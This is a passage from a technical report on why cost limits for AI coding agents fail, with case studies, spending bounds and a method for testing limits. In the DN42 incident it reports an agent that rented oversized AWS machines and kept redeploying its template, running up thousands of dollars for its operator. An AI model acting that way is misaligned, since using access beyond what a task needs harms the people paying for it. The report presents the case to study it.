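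They also found that redundancy helps even when it is imperfect. A single version failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. If the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed less than once on average.

The reason for the shared failures also applies to limits on agents, although these numbers don't apply directly. A limit is much simpler than missile interceptor software, and only one limit has to work to stop a runaway agent, whereas a vote needs a majority. But anyone who writes a cost limit has to decide how to handle retries, cancelled calls, sub-agents and missing usage figures, and two careful programmers could easily overlook the same one, especially if both ask the same model to write the code. Having the second programmer limit a different quantity, such as elapsed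 time instead of dollars, avoids more of these mistakes than giving a different person the same task.

An operator can't easily confirm that two limits fail independently by waiting for failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Limits on coding agents don't need to be that reliable, but their operators face a similar problem on a smaller scale. At the rates in the example above, an operator would see about one double failure per 925 runaway runs, and would need to see several to distinguish a rate of 0.0011 from 0.0001 with any confidence.

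## Cost limits that are read and checked but never enforced

Some programs read a cost limit from the settings file and check that the value is valid, but then run the agent without applying it. Such an unenforced limit never stops a run, whereas a soft limit stops it late and an unreliable limit stops it most of the time.

### From a setting to a stopped run

Suppose an operator writes `max_cost_usd: 5` in a settings file. Seven things have to happen before that line can stop a run.

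| Stage | What has to happen | One way it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared | The program has a setting with that name | An older version doesn't know the name and ignores it |
| Parsed | The program reads the 5 as a number | It loads a different file |
| Validated | It rejects values such as −5 or "five" | The check misses an unusual value |
| Carried | The value reaches the code that runs the agent | The line that starts the run leaves it out |
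| Metered | The program adds up what the run spends | A model has no price, so its calls count as zero |
| Compared | It compares the total with the limit | One number is in dollars and the other in cents |
| Acted on | It stops the run | An error handler catches the stop and retries |

A developer can test the first three stages in milliseconds without calling a model, because they involve only the setting. The other four happen during a run, so testing them requires spending money or simulating the spending.

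The bugs that go unfixed in cost limits tend to be the ones that make a limit too loose, because operators notice when a run stops too early. If a program compares a limit in dollars with spending in cents, a $5 limit stops the run at five cents, and the operator complains the same day. If it compares a limit in cents with spending in dollars, the same limit lets the run spend $500, and nobody complains.

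Validation can also accept a cost limit that has no effect. Most programming languages have a value called "not a number", which results from invalid arithmetic and is neither less than nor greater than any number. If the limit is set to this value, a check for negative numbers accepts it, and no amount of spending exceeds it.

### A program that passes its tests

The following pseudocode has three limits and enforces two of them.

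```
function load(file):
    s = parse(file)
    if s.max_cost_usd < 0: fail("max_cost_usd must not be negative")
    return s

function main(file, task):
    s = load(file)
    run_agent(task, s.max_seconds, s.max_output_tokens)

test: load("max_cost_usd: -1") fails
test: load("max_cost_usd: 5").max_cost_usd == 5
test: run_agent(endless_task, 2, 1000) stops within 3 seconds
test: run_agent(wordy_task, 60, 1000) stops at 1000 tokens
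```

The last line of `main` passes the time limit and the output limit to the agent, but not the cost limit. All four tests pass because two test `load`, two test `run_agent`, and none tests the line that connects them.

Common programming tools wouldn't find the mistake either. A test that ran `main` on a short task would also pass, and the tests would then have run every line of the program. A tool that searches for unused settings wouldn't flag `max_cost_usd`, but only because the program uses it in the check for negative values.

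Ordinary development can leave a limit unenforced. A developer may add a setting in one change and plan to enforce it in the next. OpenAI built Codex's rollout budget in numbered steps this way. The first added the configuration, and the third made turns abort when the budget ran out. OpenAI listed the feature as under development, so few people would have relied on it in between, but if developers abandon this kind of work after the first step, the setting remains and does nothing. Refactoring can have the same result. If `run_agent` once received all the settings and someone later changed it to receive only the ones it needed, they could easily miss one.

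### The unused budget in OpenHands

The open-source coding agent OpenHands had a limit of this kind, `max_budget_per_task`. In *feat(task): enforce a per-run cost budget for agents and sub-agents*, the contributor ak684 (2026) describes this older setting as "stored/merged, never enforced". OpenHands kept the number and combined it with others when it merged usage records, but never compared it with spending.

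The older setting belonged to the usage record of a single model. A run can use one model for the agent and another for the condenser, so a limit on the run has to apply to their combined cost. ak684 therefore added the working limit, `max_budget_per_run`, to the conversation as a whole and left the old setting in place. The code then had two budget settings with similar names, one of which had no effect.

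An AI agent tested the change by running the same scripts on the code before and after it. One script set `max_budget_per_run` to $1 on a run with $5 of recorded spending. The old code had no such setting but accepted it anyway, and took three steps before its step limit ended the run. The new code stopped after one step. Another script used a real model with a limit of $0.000001. The old code spent $0.048 and reported that the run had finished normally.

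In the old version, the function that creates a conversation discarded arguments it didn't recognise without raising an error, so a developer who followed the new instructions would have had no warning. The new version still discards them, so it probably accepts a misspelled `max_budget_per_run` too.

If the developer put the budget in an agent's definition file, the old code stored it as the text "2.5" with the file's miscellaneous notes. Anyone who inspected the loaded definition would have seen it there.

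### Why nobody notices

Validating a cost limit gives the false impression that it is enforced. An operator who types −5 by mistake and gets an error naming `max_cost_usd` will reasonably conclude that the program uses the setting. A stopped run can mislead too. The old code in the OpenHands script did stop, and only the error code showed that the step limit was responsible.

Most runs also cost less than the limit, and on those runs an enforced limit and an unenforced one look the same. If one run in 200 would exceed the limit, the chance that none of the first 100 does is about 61% (0.995^100). When a run does exceed it, the operator will notice only by comparing the bill with the setting. Even then, a $5.60 run under a $5 limit could be the normal overshoot of a soft limit.

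Automated tests rarely reach the limit, because they usually replace the model with a stand-in that returns prepared answers. According to an automated review of the OpenHands change, its test had to record spending in advance to work around a limitation of the stand-in, presumably that its answers cost nothing. A developer who overlooks this can write many tests in which the agent spends nothing and so never reaches the limit.

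An operator who believes a $5 budget is enforced may relax other limits, for example by raising the step limit from 50 to 400 so that long tasks can finish, or by turning on automatic top-ups. An unenforced cost limit can therefore be worse than none, because an operator who knew there was no cost limit would probably have kept the step limit low. How often operators relax other limits for this reason is unknown.

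### Earlier research on ignored settings

*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) described silently ignored settings long before coding agents existed. It presents a tool that works out from source code what each setting requires, then gives the program settings that break those requirements. One of the bad reactions it describes is "silent ignorance", in which the program ignores a setting without telling the user, typically because that setting takes effect only if another one is on.

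*Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examines errors that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. A web server needs its port number as soon as it starts, so a wrong port causes an immediate error. It may not need the settings for handling a failure until months later. In the mature systems studied, 14% to 93% of the settings related to reliability, depending on the system, had no special code to check them at startup. A cost limit is this type of setting because it matters only once a run has gone wrong.

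The 2016 study introduced PCheck, a tool that finds the code that will eventually use a setting and runs a safe imitation of that code at startup. PCheck would catch a backup directory that doesn't exist, but it would miss the unenforced cost limit in the pseudocode, because the value is correct and no later code uses it, so there is nothing to imitate. The study recommends checking settings earlier, which is good advice for most settings but doesn't help here, because the early check already works.

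### Options lost on the way to the provider

Some limits work only if they reach the model provider. An agent framework lets a developer set options such as the maximum length of a reply or the amount of reasoning, and translates them into the form each provider expects. If the translation leaves an option out, the provider uses its own default and the call still succeeds.

Khan groups six catalogue entries from three frameworks under the label "providerOptions-silently-dropped". Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) summarises a user's report about the LiteLLM gateway. The user found that prompt caching worked on four of five calls made directly to gpt-5.2 on Microsoft's Azure service, but on none of five made through LiteLLM. With gpt-5.1, all five calls through LiteLLM used the cache. Theory Delta attributes the difference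 to code that drops the caching option for certain models.

A reply cap, which unlike caching is a limit, could disappear in the same way and do more damage. A program that reserves money before each call might then set aside enough for 250 tokens while the model writes several thousand. A framework also has to pass on the provider's own reasoning setting correctly, which is Khan's main control for some reasoning models.

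### Budgets that apply to some requests only

A gateway's budget may cover only some of the requests it receives. The LiteLLM gateway issues its own keys to the programs that use it, and an administrator can set a personal budget for a user or a shared budget for a team. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, spending on a team's key counts only against the team's budget and any limit for that member within the team. A developer with a $20 personal budget could therefore use the key of a team with a $1,000 budget to spend the whole $1,000, if the team has set no limit for that developer.

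LiteLLM users have reported this as a bug (issue 12905). *Cost Framework*, a design document for a group of coding agents, lists it as a known fault and advises readers to exceed a budget deliberately before relying on it. Theory Delta says the gap allows unlimited overspending, but this is true only if the team has no budget either.

LiteLLM *v1.94.0* applied personal budgets to team keys by default, so users who had spent their personal budget could no longer use their team's money. LiteLLM also refused requests from its own dashboard, which uses a team key internally, so these users saw empty pages. A patch release, *v1.94.1*, reversed the change. People are much slower to notice a limit that doesn't block them than one that does, and the original gap had lasted long enough for users to write workarounds into design documents.

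The reversal may have left an ignored setting in some configuration files. Version 1.94.0 included an option, `skip_user_budget_on_team_key`, for turning the new behaviour off. LiteLLM removed the option in the patch release so that it wouldn't remain as a setting that did nothing. But according to LiteLLM's *v1.95.0*, the option has no effect if it is still in a configuration file. This is harmless for most operators, who wrote `true` to get what is now the only behaviour. An operator who wrote `false`, to make sure that personal budgets applied, now has a setting for a limit that the gateway no longer enforces.

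Unlike the deliberate exclusion in LiteLLM's issue 12905, the failure of its per-model budgets was a bug. These budgets let an administrator limit a key to, for example, $10 a month on one model. LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* lists a fix, pull request 25549, for budgets that were "silently broken for routed models", meaning models that LiteLLM reaches through its own routing names. According to CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): model_max_budget silently broken for routed models*, the fix changed the name under which LiteLLM stores the spending total. The code had probably saved spending under one name and looked it up under another, in which case the lookup would always return zero and LiteLLM would never enforce the limit.

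Another proposal, in CodSpeed's *enforce per-model budget checks on cached admin and master key auth paths*, would have added the same budget check to requests made with administrators' keys. LiteLLM closed it, apparently without merging it. The maintainers might have fixed the problem elsewhere or decided that administrators shouldn't have such limits, so the proposal alone doesn't show that LiteLLM had a fault.

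LiteLLM also documents that if a team and one of its keys both have budgets for the same model, requests with that key count only against the key's budget. An administrator can easily raise a team's total limit by accident this way. If the team's budget is $200 a month and the administrator gives one key a $50 budget to restrict it, the team can now spend $250, because the key's spending no longer counts against the $200.

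### Missing prices and missing databases

A program can't check a cost limit without a figure for what the run has spent. AgentMD, the small framework mentioned earlier, estimates costs from a built-in price table. If the table has no price for a model, AgentMD logs a warning and doesn't enforce the cost limit. The operator can add the missing price in a separate file.

The gap is most likely to appear when an operator switches to a new model before the price table includes it, which is also when the operator knows least about what a run will cost. AgentMD's other limits still apply, unless the operator has turned them off because the cost limit seemed to be enough. By default, they stop a run after 500,000 tokens, 50 tool calls or three identical tool errors in a row.

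LiteLLM's budget for the whole gateway has a similar dependency on a database. LiteLLM accepts the budget when run without one, but it loads the spending total only from a database, so it skips the budget check and keeps serving requests. This is close to the "silent ignorance" of the 2013 study, in which one setting has no effect without another, except that LiteLLM logs one warning at startup.

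When a price is missing, both products run without enforcing the cost limit, whereas Anthropic's hosted agents refuse to start. Refusing to start annoys users who are experimenting with a private model, so it isn't clearly the right choice for a general tool.

### External runners and lost counters

Docker Agent's `harness` setting can hand an agent's work to an external agent program. According to Docker, that work doesn't go through the loop that enforces budgets. A valid $5 budget in the configuration file therefore has no effect on the external program, which may or may not have its own limits.

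The problem is hard to avoid completely, because Docker Agent can't stop an external program between turns if it doesn't control those turns. It could still limit the program's total running time from outside. A cost limit would need usage figures from the program, and its precision would depend on how often the program reported them.

Even in a run that uses the normal loop, restarting the server resets Docker's money counter, along with the working-time counter described earlier. If the server restarts each time a session has spent another $4, the counter never reaches the session's $5 limit, while the cost total in the stored conversation climbs to $8, $12 and $16. The stored total is correct, but the program checks the limit against the counter.

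Separate processes can cause a similar fault without a restart. Before version 1.109.0, each LiteLLM worker process kept its own windows for per-model budgets, unless the operator had set up Redis, a database that the workers can share. If each window also had its own spending total, a key's spending could reach four times its limit across four workers.

### Faults, exclusions and user reports

The evidence for these cases differs in strength. When a maintainer merges a fix, or describes the code as dead, the fault is reasonably certain. When a company documents that a budget doesn't cover certain requests, the gap is equally certain, but it isn't a bug and an upgrade won't close it. A user's complaint may describe a fault, a misunderstanding or a mistake in their own configuration.

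A user's complaint doesn't always establish that a limit is unenforced. In *On-demand usage limit is not respected*, posted in April 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that it didn't stop anyone from exceeding the on-demand limit. The user included a reply written on Cursor's behalf, which said that Cursor lets an agent finish its current turn, up to a separate abuse limit, because stopping in the middle of a merge could leave the code in a bad state. According to the reply, Cursor should then block any new prompt, and it refunds the excess when it sends the invoice. The user's bill came to $47.29 against a limit of $40, and Cursor refunded the $7.29.

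If the reply is accurate, the limit is soft, spending overshot it by 18%, and the refund brings the customer's bill back to the limit. The report doesn't say whether a new prompt went through after the limit, which would have shown whether the reply is accurate. A refund also limits only the bill, so the agent can keep changing files at Cursor's expense.

Theory Delta reports a larger discrepancy. A LiteLLM user set a $50 budget and spent $764.78, about 15 times as much, without getting an error. Theory Delta lists this case under faults caused by simultaneous requests, where two processes update the same counter and one update is lost. That might be the cause, but the user was calling LiteLLM through a particular client library, so the requests may instead have gone through code that has no budget check. Theory Delta marks the claim as verified, but its evidence is the user's own report.

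| Limit | Stage that fails | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands, `max_budget_per_task` | Compared | Confirmed by a contributor |
| LiteLLM, per-model budget for routed models | Metered | Confirmed and fixed |
| LiteLLM, personal budget on team keys | Compared | Documented exclusion |
| LiteLLM, gateway budget without a database | Metered | Documented exclusion |
| AgentMD, model without a price | Metered | Documented exclusion |
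| Docker Agent, external agent program | Carried | Documented exclusion |
| Docker Agent, server restart | Metered | Documented exclusion |
| LiteLLM, $50 budget and $764.78 spent | Unclear | User report |
| Cursor, on-demand limit | Acted on, but late | User report, disputed |

Most of the documented cases fail at the metering stage, but that may mainly reflect which faults companies document. A company can describe a missing price or a restarted counter in a sentence, and it has good reason to warn customers. But it can't document a limit that its developers forgot to connect, so people find that kind of fault only by reading the code.

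### Khan's catalogue

Khan's catalogue, the source of the earlier retry-loop figures, is the largest collection of cases. It contains 63 confirmed incidents from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. It also has 47 supporting entries: 28 in which a maintainer acknowledged a gap, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

Khan chose projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub (users star projects they like) that either offered a budget option or had an issue whose title mentioned excessive cost. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". In the full survey, Khan recorded 167 candidates and kept the 110 that reported a loss, described a specific mechanism or included a maintainer's acknowledgement.

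To test the labels, a second person classified the entries without seeing the original labels. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. (There are three more ratings than entries because Khan renumbered some entries along the way.) Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Khan reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

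With these labels, chance agreement is about 35%, so kappa is (0.894 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 0.837. This is strong agreement, since 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The raters classified each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. Khan separately grouped the entries into confirmed incidents, gaps, requests and borderline cases, although one of the paper's tables treats the two classifications as the same. The figure of 63 is therefore less certain than the kappa suggests. Khan also warns that the scheme is weakest at separating unfixed bugs from feature requests, since an entry such as "Can we control X?" could be either.

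Agreement was much lower, at 0.44, when the raters sorted the entries into eight mechanisms. Twelve entries from six frameworks fall under missing budget controls, and six entries from three frameworks fall under dropped options. These counts include feature requests and acknowledged gaps as well as incidents, and a third rater might easily move several entries to another group.

Khan's description of the twelve also covers more than unenforced limits. It includes frameworks with no overall budget, frameworks whose budget is available only through code the operator writes, and frameworks whose budget stopped working without anyone noticing. Only the last group clearly matches the pseudocode, and Khan doesn't count it separately.

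The catalogue can't show how common these problems are. Khan selected projects partly because they had cost problems, and nobody knows how many runs those projects had in total. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor, issues in languages other than English, and incidents that companies kept private. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects grew too, and Khan doesn't claim the problem is getting worse.

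To reduce the selection problem, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without looking for cost problems. Khan collected 3,461 issues, read 186 of them, and found possible cases in 12 of the 20 projects. This makes it less likely that the first sample consisted of unusually careless projects. But only one person labelled the new cases, and Khan had read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63 possible ones. The project count also includes any project with at least one possible case, so it doesn't measure how often runs fail.

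Unenforced limits are probably underrepresented in both samples. A retry loop is easy to report because it leaves a surprising bill and a log full of repeated errors. To report an unenforced limit, a user has to remember after an expensive run that a limit should have stopped it, then rule out ordinary overshoot, so many would report the loop instead.

Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, even though maintainers often fixed bugs within a day or two of a report. This is partly because the catalogue relies on complaints, and there may be none if a developer notices that `max_cost_usd` never reaches the agent and fixes the bug before anyone loses money.

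## What gets through when one limit is missing

When a program doesn't enforce its cost limit, the size of the bill depends on the fault and on which other limits still work. This is easiest to see by taking one run, giving it several faults, and removing its limits one at a time.

### One run and four faults

Suppose an operator limits an unattended run to $10, two hours, 200 steps, and 4,000 tokens of captured text per command. As in the earlier examples, the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, and input costs $3 per million tokens without caching. Each turn takes 20 seconds and counts as one step. The figures leave out output tokens.

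The agent program checks the total spending of all agents in the run after each call, but each sub-agent has its own step counter. The time limit counts elapsed time and can kill a hung command.

Now give the run four faults, one at a time.

In the long unproductive run, a single agent keeps editing and testing without making progress. After 49 turns it has spent $9.996, so the program allows one more turn and then stops the run at $10.35, after about 17 minutes.

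In the fan-out, the parent starts 20 sub-agents that all go wrong in the same way. After six turns each, they have spent $9.00 in total. The seventh turn brings the total to $10.92, and the run ends after two minutes and 20 seconds.

In the third case, the agent starts a web server in turn 10, and the program waits for the server to exit, but it never does. The run has cost 87 cents by then and uses no more tokens.

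The last fault occurs in an otherwise normal task that needs 40 turns. In turn 10, a command prints a 400,000-token log. The program keeps 4,000 of those tokens, and the agent finishes the task for $7.44.

The table gives the limit that acts in each case and what the run has spent on input by then.

| Fault | All four limits | No cost limit | No time limit | No step limit | No output limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
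| Long unproductive run | Cost, $10.35 | Steps, $131 | Cost, $10.35 | Cost, $10.35 | Cost, $10.35 |
| 20 sub-agents | Cost, $10.92 | Steps, $2,628 | Cost, $10.92 | Cost, $10.92 | Cost, $10.92 |
| Hung command | Time, $0.87 and two hours | Time, $0.87 and two hours | None; the run never ends | Time, $0.87 and two hours | Time, $0.87 and two hours |
| Too much output | Output; task finishes at $7.44 | Output; task finishes at $7.44 | Output; task finishes at $7.44 | Output; task finishes at $7.44 | Cost, $10.24, task unfinished |

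When the cost limit is missing, the step limit stops both of the expensive faults, which is a reason to keep it even though removing it alone changes nothing. If both limits were missing, the time limit would end the long run after 360 turns, at $409, and the fan-out at $8,186.

A hung command is the only fault that no other limit catches. It mostly wastes time, though the machine it runs on may also cost money. If the machine costs $2 an hour, for example, a command that hangs from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday costs $126.

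Without the output limit, the 400,000-token log adds $1.20 to every later turn, and the cost limit ends the run after turn 17, with 23 turns still to go. The operator has spent $10.24 on an unfinished task that the agent was handling well. The operator might then mistakenly raise the cost limit. Finishing the task with the whole log in the context would cost $43, so a $45 limit would appear to solve the problem, but the next unproductive run could then cost $45.

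### The bill without a cost limit

In the table, the long run costs $131, about 13 times the intended limit, and the 20 sub-agents together cost $2,628, about 263 times the limit. The sub-agents run at the same time, so they finish in 67 minutes, as a single agent would, and the two-hour limit never stops them.

That sum is large but not fanciful. The costliest confirmed incident in Khan's catalogue is one user's report of about $2,150 in unintended spending.

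Occasional checks on the run wouldn't help much. After half an hour, the 20 agents have spent $589, less than a quarter of the final bill. They spend half the total in the last 20 minutes, and by the end they are spending $75 a minute.

If the cache works at every turn, the long run costs about $15 and the fan-out about $292. An operator can't rely on these figures, because the cache may be one of the things that fails.

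The two-hour time limit ends a run before the 200-step limit does only if turns average more than 36 seconds (7,200 / 200). At a minute per turn, it would end the run after 120 turns, at $50 for one agent or about $1,000 for 20. Many operators presumably pick a round number like two hours without working this out. A normal 40-turn task takes about 13 minutes in this example, so a 30-minute limit would leave plenty of room. It would stop the long run at $29 and the fan-out at $589.

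Sharing the step counter helps far more. If all 20 sub-agents drew on one allowance of 200 steps, they would get ten turns each and spend $17.40 in total. This would cut the fan-out's cost by more than 99% without tracking spending.

By comparison, a separate $10 cost limit for each sub-agent would let the fan-out cost $207.

An operator who trusted the broken cost limit might also have raised the step limit to 400. The time limit would then stop the run first, after 360 turns, and the bill would be $409 or $8,186, the same as with no step limit.

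### A general bound

The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any run without a cost limit. Let k be the number of agents working at once, r the highest rate at which one agent can spend, T the time limit, N the step limit for each agent, and m the price of the most expensive call. In time T, one agent can spend at most r·T. In N steps, it can spend at most N·m if each step makes one call. Both limits apply, so

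spending ≤ the smaller of k·r·T and k·N·m.

Two corrections may be needed. Calls still running when the time runs out can add as much as m for each agent. If the parent can replace sub-agents as they finish, the k in k·N·m has to count every sub-agent it starts, because each replacement gets a new set of steps. The time term only has to count the sub-agents working at once, as long as T covers the whole run.

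A guarantee requires worst-case values for r and m. With a million-token context window, a call can cost $3, and an agent that makes one such call every 20 seconds spends $540 an hour.

| | Time term | Step term | Guaranteed maximum | Spent in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | $1,080 | $600 | $600 | $131 |
| 20 agents | $21,600 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $2,628 |

The guaranteed maximum is more than four times the cost in the example, because the example's context stays less than half full. Capping the context at 80,000 tokens lowers m to 24 cents and the guaranteed maximum to $48 for one agent or $960 for 20 agents.

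Each term covers a case that the other handles badly. If calls fail quickly and the agent retries every two seconds, r could be ten times higher, but the step term doesn't change. If the program makes calls that the step counter misses, such as background calls for compaction, the time term still holds but the step term doesn't.

If k has no limit, neither does total spending. A hundred sub-agents would spend $13,140 in the same 67 minutes, each within its own limits. An operator can cap the number of agents or make them share a counter. A provider's rate limit also helps, because it applies to all the agents together. If the provider accepted at most two million input tokens a minute from the account, the agents could spend at most $6 a minute, or $720 in two hours, however many there were.

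### The accounting agent

Real incidents are harder to analyse because accounts of them usually include the bill but not the settings. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. It wasn't a coding agent, but coding agents can get into the same kind of loop.

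Help Net Security doesn't report which limits the agent had, but the cost and rate of its calls show which ones could have worked. Each call cost about $3.33, and the agent made more than four a second. A single agent with 20-second turns makes 180 calls an hour, so either this loop was much faster or many calls ran in parallel.

A two-hour time limit would not have helped, because the whole loss occurred in under an hour. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped the spending at about $670. A $10 limit checked after each call would have stopped it after about four calls, or later if many calls were running at once.

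Both estimates assume these calls counted toward the limits. At $3 per million tokens, a $3.33 call would need more than a million input tokens, so these were either calls to a much more expensive model or not model calls at all. A cost limit that adds up model tokens would miss charges from another paid service. A step limit could also miss them if one step started a tool that made thousands of requests on its own.

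Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes more detail to the same report. In that version, the agent was reconciling ledger entries for a financial company when it found a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed on it, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. The article Churchill links to doesn't contain these details, so they need to be checked against the report itself.

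Churchill recommends a spending ceiling and a cap on the rate of calls, both checked before each paid action. A rate cap lowers r in the bound above. At ten calls a minute, the accounting agent would have spent about $2,000 in an hour instead of $50,000. Slower spending gives someone time to notice, but a rate cap alone never ends a run, and the agent would still have spent $20,000 if left overnight for ten hours.

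### The DN42 bill

In May 2026, an agent asked the administrators of DN42 to register it so that it could index the network. DN42 is a volunteer network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent's operator later reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

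Most of that money went on rented machines. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services, to scan the network quickly. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, which duplicated everything the template contained. People in the discussion estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

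The operator stopped the agent after about a day, when charges appeared on a credit card, and later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, points out that these figures come from the operator and that outsiders can't check them. No control stopped the spending in time, but the public record doesn't show whether one failed or whether the operator had never set up a budget or an alert.

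None of the four limits in the worked example would have helped much here. A cost limit on model calls doesn't cover spending on rented machines. Each deployment takes one command, so the agent could make many duplicates within a 200-step limit. A two-hour time limit would have stopped further deployments but not the machines already running.

The expiry of the agent's AWS key may have been a partial limit. In its first message, the agent wrote that the key would expire the following week. If that was true, the expiry would have prevented new deployments, but it wouldn't normally have shut down machines already running. A week at the same rate would have cost about $46,000.

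AWS's older budget tool might have acted sooner, but its budget information updates at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, according to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly. The bill averaged roughly $270 an hour, so the agent could have spent between $2,200 and $3,300 between updates.

Limits on what the agent may rent take effect immediately, because AWS checks them when the request arrives. An account quota can cap the number of machines, and an organisation-wide policy can forbid large ones. In the bound, the quota limits k, which here counts machines instead of agents, and the policy limits r. If the operator had allowed at most five small machines at an illustrative five cents an hour each, a full day would have cost $6. As Kelly notes, such ceilings don't account for what a run has already spent. That seems a minor drawback for an agent like this one.

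Alerts triggered by actions can also arrive sooner than alerts triggered by costs, though someone must still be awake to act on them. InfoQ reports that AWS logs the launch of a machine within minutes, while the charge takes up to a day to appear.

InfoQ describes a second AWS case in which attackers took access keys from a small agency's server and spent $14,000 on Claude models in a day. The agency had built a chatbot meant to use Haiku, a cheap model, with an expected bill under $100. The keys gave access to every model, and restricting them to Haiku would have lowered the price of each call. Limits in the chatbot's own code couldn't have helped, because the attackers weren't running it.

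### The OpenHands benchmark run

The best-documented case is the only one in which the limits are known. In 2026, developers of the open-source coding agent OpenHands ran Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. juanmichelini reports in *Add per-instance cost cap to swe-bench runner* that the run cost $1,912, an average of $3.82 per task. Twenty-two tasks cost more than $10 each, and the most expensive cost $44.24.

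The benchmark had a step limit but no working cost limit, because OpenHands didn't enforce `max_budget_per_task`. juanmichelini lists enforcing it as one of the larger repairs still to do.

The step limit was a poor substitute because the number of steps hardly reflected the cost. The table compares the expensive tasks with those that cost between $1 and $10.

| | Over $10 | $1 to $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
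| Tasks | 22 | 453 |
| Average events in the log | 342 | 195 |
| Average prompt tokens | 11.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Share of prompt read from cache | 10.3% | 27.5% |

The expensive tasks had fewer than twice as many events but more than four times as many tokens, and more of those tokens were billed at full price. OpenHands compacted the conversation four times during the worst task, invalidating the cache each time. Only 3.6 million of that task's 32 million prompt tokens came from the cache. If nearly all of them had, the task would have cost less than $7.

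This run prompted an optional per-task cost limit, which is only a draft. juanmichelini estimates that a $10 limit would have saved about $240, but this doesn't fit the other figures. The 22 tasks cost $382, about 20% of the total. Stopping each at $10 would still have cost $220, so the limit would have saved about $160, or 8% of the run's cost.

The limit might not have been worth the savings. The agent solved 20 of those 22 tasks, and with the limit, the benchmark would have submitted some unfinished patches instead. In the worst case, the limit would have lost all 20 solutions and lowered the success rate by four percentage points to save $160, or $8 for each solution lost. Fixing the cache would save money without losing any solutions.

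This case gives some support to the view that step limits are enough. Each task had a single agent working on a well-defined bug, and the worst loss was $44, far less than $2,628.

### When time and step limits are enough

In some setups, a cost limit adds very little if the time and step limits already work.

If the operator runs the model on a machine with a fixed hourly price, the time limit also limits cost. At $2 an hour, a two-hour run costs $4 whatever the agent does, provided the machine shuts down at the end and the agent can't rent another. A flat-fee subscription also caps the cost if it has no automatic top-ups, though the agent may use up the month's allowance.

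Time and step limits can also be enough when the operator pays by the token, if the number of agents is fixed, the context is capped and the agent can't buy anything else. The operator can then calculate the maximum cost and decide whether it's acceptable. For a single agent with a context cap of 80,000 tokens, 41 steps cost at most $9.84. If the agent could fill a million-token window instead, only three steps would be guaranteed to stay within that amount.

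A step limit strict enough for the worst case also stops runs that are going well, because it doesn't adjust to the price of each turn. In the worked example, a $10 cost limit allows 50 turns if the cache never works and 163 if it always does. An operator who used a 50-step limit to get about the same protection would stop a well-cached run when it had spent only $1.44, and tasks that needed 100 turns would never finish.

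The objection is weakest for fan-out. The agent often decides during the run how many sub-agents to start, so the operator doesn't know k in advance.

Even an operator with a cost limit can use the bound to choose the step limit, in case the cost limit turns out not to work. If L is the largest loss the operator could accept, the step limit for each agent should be no higher than

N = L / (k·m).

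If the acceptable loss is $100 and each call costs at most 24 cents, a single agent can take 416 steps. If the run may use 20 agents, each can take only 20 steps, which is too few for many coding tasks. A shared counter of 416 steps also keeps the loss within $100, and it lets one agent take more steps when the others need fewer.

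## Testing that each limit stops a run

An operator can test a limit by deliberately making a run exceed it. With a stand-in for the model provider, the test costs nothing and covers every stage from setting the limit to stopping the run.

### A test for the cost limit

The test should use the same command and the same kind of settings file as a real run.

1. Replace the provider with a stand-in, a small local server that answers in the provider's format. Each answer requests a harmless command, so the loop has no reason to end. Each also reports 50,000 ordinary input tokens, 100,000 tokens read from the cache and 8,000 output tokens. At $3, $0.30 and $15 per million, these cost 15, 3 and 12 cents, or 30 cents a call.
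2. Set the cost limit to $1 and put every other limit out of reach, for example at 1,000 steps and one hour.
3. Make the stand-in's 20th answer end the run, so that the test finishes even if the limit doesn't work.
4. Start the run and let it pass $1.
5. Check how many calls the stand-in received, what reason the program gave for stopping and how much spending it recorded. Wait a minute and check that no more calls have arrived.
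6. Remove the cost limit and run the test again. The run should now make all 20 calls, which confirms that the cost limit caused the first stop.

A program that checks spending after each call should stop after four calls. One that reserves money before each call should make at most three. The table shows how some common faults would appear in a program that checks after each call.

| Calls | Stated reason | Recorded spending | Likely explanation |
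| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Cost limit | $1.20 | The limit works |
| 4 | Cost limit | $1.08 | Cached input counts as free |
| 6 | Cost limit | $1.08 | Output doesn't count |
| 2 | Cost limit | $1.14 | Cached input counts at full price |
| 1 | Cost limit | $0.30 | The program reads $1 as one cent |
| 20 | Finished | $6.00 | The program never compares spending with the limit |
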